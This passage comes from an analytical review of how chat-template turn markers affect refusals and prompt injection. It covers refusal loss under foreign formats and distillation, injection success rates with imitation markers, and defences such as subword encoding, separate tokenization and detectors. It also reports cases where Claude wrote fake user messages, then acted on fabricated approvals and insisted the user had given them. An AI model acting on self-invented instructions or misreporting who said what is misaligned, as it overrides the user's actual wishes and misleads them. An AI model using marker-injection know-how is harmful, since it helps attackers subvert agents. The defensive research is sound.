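Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by adding template tokens. They gave models a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, which the models usually continued. With 500 tokens of such an answer already in place, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in 0.4% of the AdvBench cases. The refusal rate rose to 90.8% when the team checked at intervals by inserting the header that normally opens the assistant's turn. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could tell harmful from harmless answers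 much better at any of the header's special tokens, or at its word "assistant", than at an ordinary line break, and "assistant" often worked best.

This may explain Llama 3's results in *ChatBug*. Llama 3's native header, Vicuna's label and ChatML all contain the word "assistant" just before the answer, but the version without a template does not. The idea also fits Vicuna, whose tokenizer splits the all-caps "ASSISTANT" in its own label into four pieces, none of which appears in ChatML's lowercase version.

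But the role word can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 refused in both foreign formats even though its native template doesn't contain the word. Llama 3 also refused whether the word was capitalised or lowercase, although its tokenizer encodes the two differently. Some models seem to recognise the start of an assistant's turn in many forms, while others depend on the exact tokens from their training.

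### Training in one format and testing in another

If a model kept its behaviour separately for each format, training in a new format would not change how it behaves in the old one. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment directly relevant to this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, although they were studying how companies could customise a model without weakening its refusals.

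They trained Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K's school math problems in one format and tested it in several. They also collected 400 harmful requests, called DirectHarm4, from four categories on which fine-tuned models often fail. GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as compliance. The table covers three of their formats. "Short text" is a minimal prompt in plain words, "Alpaca text" uses the wording of the Alpaca dataset, and neither contains Llama 2's instruction tags. Each cell gives the percentage of math problems the model solved, then the percentage of harmful requests it complied with, averaged over three training runs.

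| Trained in | Tested in short text | Tested in Alpaca text | Tested in Llama 2's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.3 / 11.8 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 20.3 / 2.8 |
| Short text | 33.0 / 40.1 | 27.0 / 29.5 | 31.9 / 7.8 |
| Alpaca text | 6.1 / 17.2 | 34.0 / 57.5 | 21.3 / 4.9 |
| Llama 2's tags | 25.1 / 34.1 | 20.8 / 33.5 | 33.4 / 11.0 |

The model trained in the Alpaca format is a small-scale case of a template change. It was first trained as an assistant with Llama 2's tags, then trained further in the Alpaca format, and tested in both. In the Alpaca format, the further training raised its mathematics score from 9.1% to 34.0% and its compliance with harmful requests from 16.3% to 57.5%. With Llama 2's tags, its behavior changed little, with mathematics rising from 20.3% to 21.3% and compliance from 2.8% to 4.9%.

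With the old tags, the short-text model solved 31.9% of the problems, almost as many as the model trained with those tags, so the formats are not completely separate. Its new skill carried over to the old format, but most of the damage to its refusals did not. How much carries over therefore depends on the two formats and on the behaviour.

The effects of training also carried over more strongly from the native format to the text formats than in the other direction. Training on the mathematics problems in Llama 2's tags doubled or tripled harmful compliance in both text formats, to about 34%. Training in either text format raised harmful compliance to no more than 7.8% when the tags were used.

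The model treated the prompt's wording as part of the format, along with the markers. Lyu and colleagues put the Alpaca wording inside Llama 2's tags and trained the model on OpenOrca, a broader collection of instructions. After this training, in a single run, the model complied with 44.8% of harmful requests in the combined form but only 5.0% with the tags alone. When trained with the tags alone, it complied at high rates in both forms (42.5% and 36.3%).

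A safety prompt had a similar effect. Training on mathematics with Llama 2's recommended safety prompt raised compliance with harmful requests under that prompt from 0% to 18.1%. Training without the prompt and adding it only for the test gave a rate of 1.1%. The model trained with the prompt was also noticeably less safe under differently worded safety prompts, so the effect wasn't limited to the exact wording used in training.

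Adding a safety prompt only at test time helped GPT-3.5, but its results otherwise followed the pattern less closely. Training it on mathematics in a simple chat format slightly lowered its compliance in that format, from 27.3% to 22.8%. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand what lets a model carry behaviour from one template to another.

These runs were also short and used narrow data. A developer who changes templates normally retrains on a much wider range of conversations, including refusals, and this broader training should carry more of the new behaviour into the old format.

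### When a smaller model learns from a larger one

In September 2026, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), found the same imbalance with newer models and a different kind of training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each next token. The training error combined this with ordinary learning from example answers:

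*L* = (1 − *α*)*L*<sub>answers</sub> + *αL*<sub>teacher</sub>

The team set *α* to 0.5, giving both parts equal weight. They used harmless instructions, either in the student's native chat template or in a plain format with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". Each student had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests that each student fulfilled, first in its native template and then in the plain format.

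| Student | Before distillation | After distillation in the plain format | After distillation in the native template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 / 35.2 | 27.4 / 50.6 | 30.9 / 54.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 / 19.9 | 19.2 / 41.0 | 51.4 / 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.3 / 44.9 | 34.9 / 57.7 | 41.0 / 54.1 |

Distillation in the plain format weakened refusals in that format by 13 to 21 percentage points, but changed refusals in the native template by about 3 points at most. Distillation in the native template weakened refusals in both formats. Sturdier refusals in the native template can't be the only reason for this difference, because training in that template severely weakened Gemma's refusals there.

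The students' activations changed in the same way. For each model, the team computed a "refusal direction", the difference between its average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones. In tests with the native template, the direction after plain-format distillation had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, where 1 means no change. After distillation in the native template, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75. Plain-format training had apparently left intact most of what the model used for refusing in its native format.

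Llama's results were more mixed on a second benchmark, HarmBench. Distillation in the plain format slightly lowered its harmful compliance in that format but raised it from 12.2% to 29.8% in the native template. Training in a new format can therefore still weaken refusals in the old one.

It is less clear why native-template distillation does so much harm. Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's format is the main cause, and they tested this by giving the teacher and student different formats. Gemma fulfilled 51.4% of the SORRY-Bench requests when both had used the chat template, 18.3% when only the student had, 16.9% when only the teacher had, and 19.2% when neither had. The student's format alone made little difference, and the large loss of refusals in this test appeared only when both used the chat template. This fits their further claim that matched chat templates are the main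 source of the harm. But Gemma also fulfilled 53.2% after ordinary training in the chat template with no teacher, so the loss can occur without a matching teacher.

The team also removed parts of the native template to see which ones the refusals depended on. These are the harmful compliance rates on HarmBench, in percent, for the original models before distillation.

| Model | Full template | No sequence or turn boundaries | No role markers | Request alone |
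|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 16.4 | 22.3 | 35.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 32.1 |

No single part of the template accounts for the refusals in all three models. For Gemma and Qwen, a template without role markers was worse than no template. A nearly correct format therefore isn't necessarily safer than a plainly different one. This matters for retired templates because many differ from their successors in only a few markers.

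### Test scores with and without the template

Ability scores also change with the format, but the native format doesn't always score highest. The clearest comparison comes from Llama 2-Chat before Lyu and colleagues trained it further, because the model and the mathematics problems stayed the same. It solved 20.3% of the problems with its own tags, 15.3% in short text and 9.1% in Alpaca text. Putting the Alpaca wording inside the tags raised the score to 20.6%, so the model apparently needed the tags to perform at its best. Adding the recommended safety prompt, which is also part of the native format, cut the score to 6.5%.

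*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that the native chat template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually by a lot. That seems to contradict the Llama 2 result, but the scoring method may explain the difference. One of the tests, MMLU-Pro, uses the answer letter with the highest score after a single pass and doesn't let the model write anything. A chat model normally starts its turn with a sentence or some reasoning, so its template may make a bare letter less natural. If the other tests restrict the models in similar ways, the result is weak evidence of how well they would answer a real user.

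A benchmark can use the correct role markers and still get the format wrong. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises a common testing toolkit whose chat version of MMLU-Pro asks for step-by-step thinking in the messages themselves. Qwen 3 learned to reason between special thinking markers, and this setup has no place for them.

Broad comparisons between models hold up better than exact scores when the format changes. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measures how closely models agree with a reference ranking of answers. Qwen2.5's post-trained models beat their base models at every size, with or without the chat template, though the margins for the 3B and 7B chat models were much larger with it. Much of what a model learns in post-training is therefore available outside its template, but a single score in a foreign format can be misleadingly high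 or low.

### Unfamiliar input or an older mode?

Lost refusals are not always evidence about old formats, because any model may behave badly when its input looks unlike its training data. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) notes that a Llama model produces degenerate output if the software leaves out the single token that began every document in its training. In *ChatBug*, at least half of Vicuna's responses without a template contained no refusal phrase but were not classed as harmful by Llama Guard 2. Many of these may have been rambling or irrelevant. A search for refusal phrases counts such responses as safety failures, while a judge that looks for harmful content counts them as safe, so confused output can distort the results in either direction.

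Confusion doesn't explain GPT-3.5's results, though. When the prompts used Vicuna's labels, Llama Guard 2 judged 77.7% of GPT-3.5's responses harmful, so the format had removed the model's refusals while usually leaving it able to understand and answer the request.

Refusals and abilities may not carry over together, because models process them separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares activations at two positions and concludes that those at the last token of the request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the template mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. A model could therefore recognise a harmful request in a foreign format and still not refuse it. The persona that the format triggers may also matter. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a compliant persona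 controls whether Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse. If a foreign format triggers a persona other than the usual assistant, the refusals could disappear while the knowledge remains.

Even so, a coherent answer without a refusal isn't evidence that a model has reverted to an older mode. GPT-3.5 isn't known to have been trained on Vicuna's labels, so it can't have been reverting to one. It may have learned to answer questions in many formats but to refuse in fewer of them.

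As with single markers, a fair test compares the old format with an invented one of the same shape. If an older mode has survived, only the old format should bring back the earlier version's behaviour. In the Llama 2 model trained in Alpaca text, the old tags brought back nearly all of its old mathematics score and most of its old refusals. But in short text, which was not its native format either, its rate of harmful compliance also stayed fairly close to the original, at 17.2% compared with 11.8%. The new training may have had little effect outside Alpaca text, in which case the model has no separate old mode to return to.

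## Do models write old turn markers themselves?

In 2026, users reported that Claude sometimes writes a message in the user's voice, mistakes it for a real instruction and acts on it. A few of these messages begin with "Human:", the label from Anthropic's old format. Users almost certainly saw what they describe, but their reports don't show that the label is left over from earlier training.

*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, by Edward James Young, gives the clearest account. Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to monitor training runs in an unattended loop. Between checks, Claude wrote itself messages that began with "Human:" and then followed them. The programmer Gareth Dwyer had noticed something similar on 27 January, as described in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026). In April, Dwyer's *Claude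 mixes up who said what* (2026) added cases from other people, including a user called nathell. Another report, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, describes a session on 27 May. It was posted on the forum of Cursor, another programming tool that can run Claude.

| Report | Software and model | "Human:" label | What Claude wrote as the user | What Claude did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
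| Young | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Yes | Sometimes, new monitoring instructions | Changed its monitoring |
| A comment on Young's post | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | None shown | Approval to save its changes | Read a file before the user interrupted |
| Dwyer, on a draft article | Claude Code, version not given | None mentioned | The typos were intentional and it should publish | Published the draft |
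| Dwyer, on a flight search | Claude Code, version not given | None mentioned | The results so far were enough | Left the search unfinished |
| nathell | Claude Code, version not given | None mentioned | Approval to save its progress | Took this as the user's approval |
| Cursor user | Cursor, Opus 4.7 | Yes, with a date and tags | "I choose B", in Chinese | Answered as if the user had chosen |

Only Young's report and the Cursor report involve the old label. The others show that Claude can confuse its own words with the user's, which is a wider problem. When Dwyer asked about the published typos, Claude insisted that Dwyer had given the instruction.

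Nobody has published how often models write false user messages. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months, and Young noticed it over a couple of days. Most reports come from agents, but this may only be because agents take more turns. If a model writes a false user message once in every 10,000 turns, a person who exchanges 20 messages with it would almost never see one. An agent that checks a training run every five minutes takes 2,016 turns in a week, so the chance that it writes at least one is 1 − 0.9999<sup>2016</sup>, or about 18%.

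### How a reply runs on into the next turn

If a model finishes an answer but writes something other than its stop marker, generation continues, and the most likely text is what the user would say next.

In the old format, "Human:" marked the end of a turn, so a model that wrote it after every answer was behaving correctly, and users never saw the label. If a developer switches to a new stop marker and no longer stops on the old one, a model that still writes "Human:" produces a visible label followed by an invented message. The model may then immediately make a tool call, which the agent's software carries out like any other.

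This would explain Young's observations, but training on a new stop marker works directly against the habit. An old label would therefore be most likely to survive in situations that the new training rarely covered. These may include long unattended loops. Dwyer's readers also suggested conversations that nearly fill the model's context window, but nobody has compared these with conversations of ordinary length.

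### Where the label could come from

The word "Human" suggests that the marker is left over from an older format, because Anthropic's customers have sent messages with the role "user" since 2024. A model that only copied the current interface would probably write "User:".

But the label may still be in the token sequence that Claude reads. If so, Claude is writing a marker from its current format in the wrong place, and the reports don't involve an old format.

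Claude could also have learned the label from public text. A change to GitLab's code, made to fix a prompt for Anthropic's models, contains both "Human:" and "Assistant:", and the training data of any model trained on public code may include many such prompts. The label would still come from an old format, but through documents rather than the training of an earlier Claude.

The Cursor case points more towards copying from the conversation. The false message had a date, a time and "user_query" tags around the words "I choose B", none of which were part of Anthropic's old format. Cursor's staff explained that the model was echoing tags from the wrapper Cursor puts around prompts, and they listed "Human:" among them. They didn't make clear whether the wrapper actually includes that label. If it does, Claude could have copied the label from its prompt without any memory of the 2023 format. Otherwise,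 the label must have come from Claude's training or its native template.

It is also unclear what was in the files Young's agent was reading. Logs from training a language model can contain sample conversations, and the conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset use the old labels. One such transcript in the context would be enough to suggest the label.

Two other reports describe similar behaviour but don't mention "Human:", so a model can evidently lose track of whose turn it is without Anthropic's old label. Bolt, which makes an AI application builder, announced that Opus 4.7 occasionally wrote "system-style messages", such as remarks on whether code was malicious. Bolt called this a formatting issue in the model's output and told users they could switch to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet in the meantime. In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity complained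 that Gemini kept replying to its own messages with no new input. Google's staff passed the complaint on for investigation without giving a cause.

### A fault in the software

Dwyer at first blamed the software that runs Claude, arguing that it was filing the model's internal reasoning under the user's name. This would explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had written the messages, but it explains their wording less well. In the flight search, the message included thanks to Claude, pleasure that "we" had got past a captcha, and a promise to check another site by hand. Reasoning seldom sounds like that. Even if the software attached the wrong name to this message, the model still had to write it. Dwyer later stopped presenting the software explanation as settled, and added that readers had seen the same thing with other software and models, including on ChatGPT's website.

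Software faults contribute to some cases. Cursor's staff confirmed that their program sometimes added a hidden note that the previous reply had been interrupted, even when the model had finished, so the model started a new turn. In *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, another user reported the same fault with Opus 4.7 when the context was about three quarters full. In the May session, this fault and the echoed tags together created a loop that used up part of the user's paid allowance. Cursor later reported that the false notes had become much less common in newer versions, but it was still tracking the false "Human:" blocks, so the two problems probably have different causes.

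A subtler software explanation fits several of the Claude Code cases. Agents run commands in the background, and when one finishes, the software sends the model a notice and lets it write again. In the case described under Young's post, Claude had just asked whether it should save its changes when a notice arrived that a background task had finished. Claude then wrote "Yes, please commit." The same thing happened to nathell, whose background commands finished while Claude was waiting for an answer. In both cases, the model had ended its turn properly, but the software then had it generate more text where the user's answer belonged, and it wrote that answer itself.

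This account doesn't depend on a missed stop marker or an old label, so it fits the cases where nobody reported either. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view, because it later changed Claude Code's notices to state that no human input has occurred, so that the model would not act on fabricated approvals. This is the closest thing to an official explanation, and it doesn't mention an old format. A different hidden fault is still possible. Another Claude Code bug passed several human and automated reviews and occurred only in stale sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm its cause.

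One commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* worried that a model could avoid choosing between obeying and cheating by inventing a user who lets it skip a test. Several of the invented messages did make Claude's work easier, by excusing the typos or ending the search. But "yes" is also the most common reply from real users to "Shall I commit this?", so the convenient answers are weak evidence for this explanation.

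### Models that write the user's part on request

Researchers can deliberately make chat models write user messages, which shows that the ability survives post-training. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used it to produce training data. For multi-turn conversations, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a system message, a user's request and an answer, then opened a new user turn for the model to fill. The model wrote a follow-up question. The system message gave it some help by telling it to expect follow-up questions.

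*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) measured how well 11 open models write the user's next turn. After each model answered a question, the researchers added its native header for a user turn and let it continue. Another model judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments agreed fairly well with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.726, where 1 is perfect agreement).

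When the software always chose the most likely token, most models almost never wrote a genuine follow-up. They repeated the original question, continued as the assistant or wrote planning notes. Sampling more randomly, at a temperature of 1, raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups from 0% to 22% on school mathematics problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 47% on the science questions, but gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1% on the mathematics. Model size made little consistent difference. Qwen3.5-9B once questioned the chemistry in its own answer, while the 27B model, given the same question, copied the original prompt.

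The researchers also changed how the assistant's answer ended. In one example, GLM-4.7 had written a poem, and the user turn it generated next consisted of planning notes. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the end of the poem, the model instead replied as a user who liked it but had asked for at least 350 words. When they cut an answer off partway, the same model similarly wrote "Complete your answer." An open question seems to make a believable user reply much more likely. This is relevant to the Claude reports because Claude had just asked the user a question in at least three of them.

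Shekkizhar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B to collaborate better over several turns, and its follow-up rate rose even though the training targeted only the assistant's messages. Training agents for long conversations may therefore also make them better at imagining the user.

In all these experiments, however, the researchers supplied the user header and the model only had to fill in the turn. The experiments show where a believable user message could come from once "Human:" is in the text, but not how often a model would write that label unprompted. They also used each model's current header, not a retired one.

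Further training can make a model print the headers itself, as it did in *Olmo 3*. A user on Hugging Face's forum reported a similar problem in *Zephyr tags in repsonse, after fin etuning*. After fine-tuning, a small model began its answers with a ChatML assistant header and sometimes went on to open a user turn, which the original model had not done. The headers stopped appearing when the poster set the training template to ChatML instead of taking it from the tokenizer.

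The likely cause is a mismatch between the format in training and the format in use, but the post doesn't make clear which format the faulty run used. The model may have learned the ChatML markers from the new training, or the new training may have used another format and the markers may be left over from earlier training. Only in the second case would an old format have persisted. A second dataset in the same layout caused no leak, so the template setting alone can't explain it.

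### What the logs would have to show

A handful of reports can prove that a behavior occurs at least occasionally, but not how often, because people post about the one strange turn and not the thousands of normal ones. Screenshots also show what the software displayed, which may differ from what the model read and wrote.

Anthropic could settle most of this from its own records. The raw output would show whether the model or the software produced "Human:", and whether the label came before or after the stop marker. The full prompt would show whether a file, a wrapper or the native template had already put the label in the context. If Anthropic searched 30,000 turns whose prompts did not contain the label and found none in which the model wrote it, Anthropic could be about 95% confident that the rate in such turns was below one in 10,000.

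Measuring the probability that a model assigns to an old turn marker would be more sensitive than waiting for the model to write one, which happens rarely. At the end of a finished answer, an experimenter could compare the probability of two line breaks and "Human:" with that of "User:" and several invented labels, then repeat the test after background notices and in very long conversations. If the marker is left over from training, the model should favour the exact old form even when nothing in the context suggests it. If the model is copying the label from the context, the label's probability should fall sharply once the experimenter removes every earlier example from the prompt.

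Open models allow a cleaner version of the test because their templates are public. Anyone with Llama 4's weights could compare how likely the model is to spell out Llama 3's header when it finishes a turn with how likely it is to spell out a header that Meta never used.

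## What does the leftover response cost, and how much can the serving software remove?

Some injected instructions succeed without any markers, so only part of an attack's success rate is due to the format around it. The cost of an old or foreign format *f* is the part it adds:

cost(*f*) = ASR(*f*) − ASR(plain text)

Both attack success rates are for the same instruction, with and without the format's wrapper. Dividing the difference between them by the same difference for the model's native template gives the share of the native effect that the other format achieves. Chang and colleagues' AgentDojo results give two very different shares.

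| Model and foreign template | Plain text (%) | Foreign template (%) | Native template (%) | Foreign cost (points) | Native cost (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, ChatML | 0.3 | 10.8 | 51.4 | 10.5 | 51.1 | about a fifth |
| Qwen3, Kimi-K2's template | 17.5 | 47.0 | 54.8 | 29.5 | 37.3 | about four fifths |

In the benchmark's 389 cases, ChatML raised the number of successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b from 1 to 42. Kimi-K2's template raised the number on Qwen3 from 68 to 183, though some of that increase may come from the end marker that the two templates share. Nobody has measured this effect for a format that a model is known to have used and dropped.

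The harm from the leftover response also depends on the task. In InjecAgent, ChatML markers made the attack on Llama 4 less successful, so a filter that removed the markers but left the instruction would probably have made the attack more successful.

An injection may also stop the agent from finishing the user's own task. GPT-4o completed 69.7% of users' tasks when the injected instruction was in plain text, 54.2% when it was in ChatML, and 76.1% when it was in Grok-2's template, which had made the injection less successful. gpt-oss-120b completed 66.7% of tasks with no injection, 19.6% with a plain-text injection, and 18.8% with the injection in its native template, so almost none of the loss was due to the template's markers.

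### From a success rate to an incident

These rates apply only after the attacker's text has reached an agent that has the tools to carry out the instruction, so they don't predict how often an agent will cause harm in ordinary use. If an agent reads 200 web pages a day and one page in 100,000 contains such an instruction, it would read 0.73 of those pages a year. An attack would then succeed about once every 13 years at ChatML's success rate of 10.8%, and less than once every 400 years at the plain-text rate of 0.3%.

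All the numbers except the two success rates are invented, and they would be completely different for an attacker who targets one agent. If someone emailed the agent 20 times and each attempt had an independent 10.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.892<sup>20</sup>, or about 90%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a model that doesn't follow an instruction once is more likely not to follow it again.

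Products also have protections outside the model. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a check for suspicious links and a filter that stops Gemini from displaying images from external addresses, which an attacker could use to send data out. Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* advises app makers to require a person's explicit approval before a model sends a message, makes a purchase or changes a setting. AgentDojo doesn't include a person who can refuse an action, so users of a product with an approval step might decline many of the actions that attacks trigger in the benchmark.

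The risk from an old format also depends on the attacker's other options. An attacker who knows the model and can use its native markers gains little from a weaker old format. Old and foreign formats matter more when the attacker doesn't know which model will process the text, or when the serving software has blocked the native markers.

### A software fault

Serving software can block native markers because their extra effect comes partly from how that software handles text. In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this point that year, calling the conversion of typed markers into reserved tokens equivalent to SQL injection. OpenAI had already made the same comparison in its ChatML document. In both cases, a program joins its own commands and untrusted text into one string, and the next program can't tell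 them apart.

An option that Hugging Face added in August 2023 prevents the conversion. In Willison's example, it splits the assistant marker of Microsoft's Phi-3 model into six ordinary tokens instead of one reserved token. Willison expected Hugging Face's chat template function to handle this correctly but wanted confirmation. Two years after the option was added, at least one popular server, vLLM, still allowed the conversion. Zhan and colleagues put six chat and tool markers into users' messages and tool outputs in vLLM 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as reserved tokens. The fault can also affect the server itself, since *Token Injection* (Ding, 2025) presents reserved tokens in the input as a way to crash inference software.

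Developers have four main ways to handle markers in untrusted text. Their effects depend mainly on whether the marker still has a reserved token in the model's tokenizer.

| Measure | Native marker with a reserved token | Retired marker that is still reserved | Retired marker that is no longer reserved, or foreign marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | The request fails | The request fails | No effect unless the developer adds the marker to the list |
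| Delete the marker | Only the instruction remains | Only the instruction remains | No effect unless the developer adds the marker to the list |
| Encode it as subwords | The text remains without the reserved token | The text remains without the reserved token | No effect |
| Use a detector | May block the whole text | May block the whole text | May block the whole text, depending on what the detector has learned |

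The first three rows assume that the software recognises every reserved token, which is often untrue.

### Rejecting or deleting the marker

Rejecting text that contains a marker is the simplest measure, but it also blocks people who have a good reason to use that text. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop described learning about language models from a code repository that contained ChatML's message-start marker. Sourcegraph's coding assistant refused to use the files. A reply on the company's forum explained that the refusal was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection, and another user suggested replacing the marker with a safe equivalent instead.

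OpenAI's interface has also rejected such text. In *Failed to generate output due to special tokens in the input*, a developer complained that requests that had worked a few days earlier now returned an error. The developer had no control over the input, and the error message didn't name the token responsible. Rejection also means that anyone who puts a reserved marker on a web page can stop an agent from reading that page.

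Deleting a marker lets the request proceed but changes what the user wrote. In *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, Carlini (2023) found that GPT-4 behaved as if the end-of-text marker was missing from a user's message. An outside observer couldn't tell whether the software had deleted the marker or the model had ignored it. Either way, if a user asked about the marker, GPT-4 would respond as if the question didn't mention it. Deletion also can't be undone, because a page that explains a marker can end up identical to one that leaves it out.

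Carlini had discovered this by accident while GPT-4 was writing code for a tokenizer. The model wrote the end-of-text marker in its answer and then started writing about obesity. Carlini guessed that this marker separated documents in pretraining, that chat training had used a different one to end replies, and that the software stopped generation only at the second. If that guess is right, GPT-4 still responded to a marker from an earlier stage of its training. The marker separated documents rather than speakers, so the case only partly resembles an old chat format. Input filters can't prevent this, because the model writes the marker itself.

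A developer can add old and foreign markers to the list of strings to reject or delete. This is reasonable for ChatML, whose markers rarely occur outside technical text, but not for plain-text labels. "Human:" and "User:" appear in interviews, plays, support tickets and manuals, so a filter that removed them would damage far more legitimate text than injected text.

Even a perfect deletion filter leaves the instruction itself in place, so at best it brings the success rate down to the plain-text rate, which was 0.3% for gpt-oss-120b in AgentDojo but 17.5% for Qwen3.

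### Encoding untrusted text as ordinary subwords

Subword encoding leaves the text intact and removes only the reserved tokens. PyTorch's training library, torchtune, does this for Llama 3, and its code comments describe encoding any special token found in text as regular text. Zhan and colleagues' InjecAgent results also show how much of the native markers' harmful effect this removes, relative to the same injection with plain labels such as "System:".

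| Model | Direct harm: cost before / after (points) | Data stealing: cost before / after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 / −11.9 | 46.1 / −4.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 53.9 / −4.9 | 19.1 / −18.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5 / 11.1 | 84.3 / 19.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.4 / 54.9 | 49.3 / 47.9 |

Subword encoding removed the entire effect of the leftover response on Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, where the native markers then worked less well than plain labels. It removed more than three quarters of the effect on GLM-4.5. On Qwen3-8B, it removed only about 15% in the direct-harm cases and almost none in the data-stealing cases, because that model responds mostly to the markers' text.

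The benefit also varies between tasks on the same model. In AgentDojo, subword encoding cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 26.3% to 4.7% in the travel tasks, but only from 21.0% to 18.4% in the banking tasks. Zhan and colleagues also found that altered markers can recover much of the effect that subword encoding blocks.

Subword encoding changes nothing for a marker that was never reserved in the model's tokenizer. Turning it on for gpt-oss would leave the full 10.5-point loss from ChatML, because that model already receives ChatML's markers as ordinary pieces. For Kimi-K2's template on Qwen3, the option would split the end marker that the two models share but leave the template's opening markers unchanged. Nobody has measured how much of the 29.5-point loss would remain.

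The measure can even make a current marker resemble an old one. Mistral's tokenizer splits an instruction tag typed by a user into pieces that are close to the company's first format, though Ministral-3-8B showed no sign of having retained that format.

### Markers that the standard option misses

The Hugging Face option works only on tokens declared special in a model's configuration. Developers often add other tokens, such as those around a tool call or its result, without declaring them special. The option leaves these in place, although an agent receives much of its untrusted text through tool results.

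To measure how common this is, Zhan and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. They encoded the text of every added token with the option on and with it off. If the text remained the same single token both times, the option had missed it. They counted a missed token only if someone could produce it by writing its text inside a message.

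The 400 models used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the option missed between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers, with a median of 4. The affected models included Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but the option missed no such markers in Llama-3.1 or gpt-oss. It missed a speaker marker in only four models.

On the four affected models tested, imitation tool markers worked 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points better as reserved tokens than as text. They were still 18 points less effective than imitation system turns on Qwen3-32B and 51 points less effective on GLM-4.5. The survey therefore shows a widespread gap in the standard protection, but it doesn't show that 255 models are as exposed as they would be with no protection.

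The survey covered each model's tokenizer as it was at the time and didn't include a search for retired markers. If a developer stopped declaring a marker special but left it in the vocabulary as a single token, the option could also miss that marker, even though the model was once trained to treat it as a turn boundary.

### Encoding trusted and untrusted text separately

A better fix is to tokenize the template and the messages separately. Zhan and colleagues' version separately encodes the trusted text before a tool result, the tool result, and the trusted text after it. The normal tokenizer encodes the trusted text and turns the real markers into reserved tokens, while a copy that never looks for special tokens encodes the tool result. The software then joins the three lists of token numbers. If it joined the text instead and tokenized it again, any marker in the tool result would become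 a reserved token.

This also covers the tool markers that the standard option misses and requires no training, but the software must track where each piece of text came from. Tracking is fairly easy for role markers, because the template supplies all the real ones and the contents of a message never need to produce any.

Zhan and colleagues warn against the shortcut of calling the lower-level part of the tokenizer directly. It correctly splits the markers a developer would probably test, but drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji. Some tokenizers also need extra work. Kimi-K2's five tool markers are in its base vocabulary, so the encoder has to exclude those five token IDs explicitly and spell the text with other tokens.

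llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a similar feature called input marking. When its template engine fills in a conversation, it labels each piece of text that came from the input and keeps the label when the template changes the text, for example by converting it to lowercase. The engine then outputs a list of labelled pieces instead of one string, and the server can decide which pieces may contain special tokens.

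Input marking can conflict with the way developers write templates. Some templates build a marker by putting the message's role name between two delimiters. Because the role name came from the input, llama.cpp treats it as user text and the marker doesn't work as intended. Other templates add a space before a message so that the tokenizer can combine it with the first word, but with input marking, the space becomes a separate token. Google says its template engine, Minja, does not aim to address the "glaring" prompt injection risks of current chat templates.

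Separate encoding seems to affect honest users very little. Zhan and colleagues applied it to 545 ordinary AgentDojo tool outputs and 17 from InjecAgent, and it changed no tokens on any of three models. In 57 AgentDojo tasks without an injection, each run three times, agents completed 69.0% with separate encoding and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant and is probably variation between runs, because the encoding gives the model the same tokens whenever the text contains no markers.

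Those outputs don't cover the work of the people most likely to notice a difference, such as developers who work with chat logs, training data or documentation about templates. Their text contains markers, which separate encoding deliberately splits. The model can still read and discuss the text, which it couldn't do if the software rejected or deleted it, but nobody has tested whether the model does this as well as before.

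### Detectors

A detector examines the text itself, so it could in principle catch an old or foreign marker that has no reserved token. Chang and colleagues tested two detectors on Qwen3 and Grok-3: an open classifier from Protect AI, built on the older language model BERT, and Lakera Guard, a commercial service. Both lowered the success rate of every type of attack the researchers tried.

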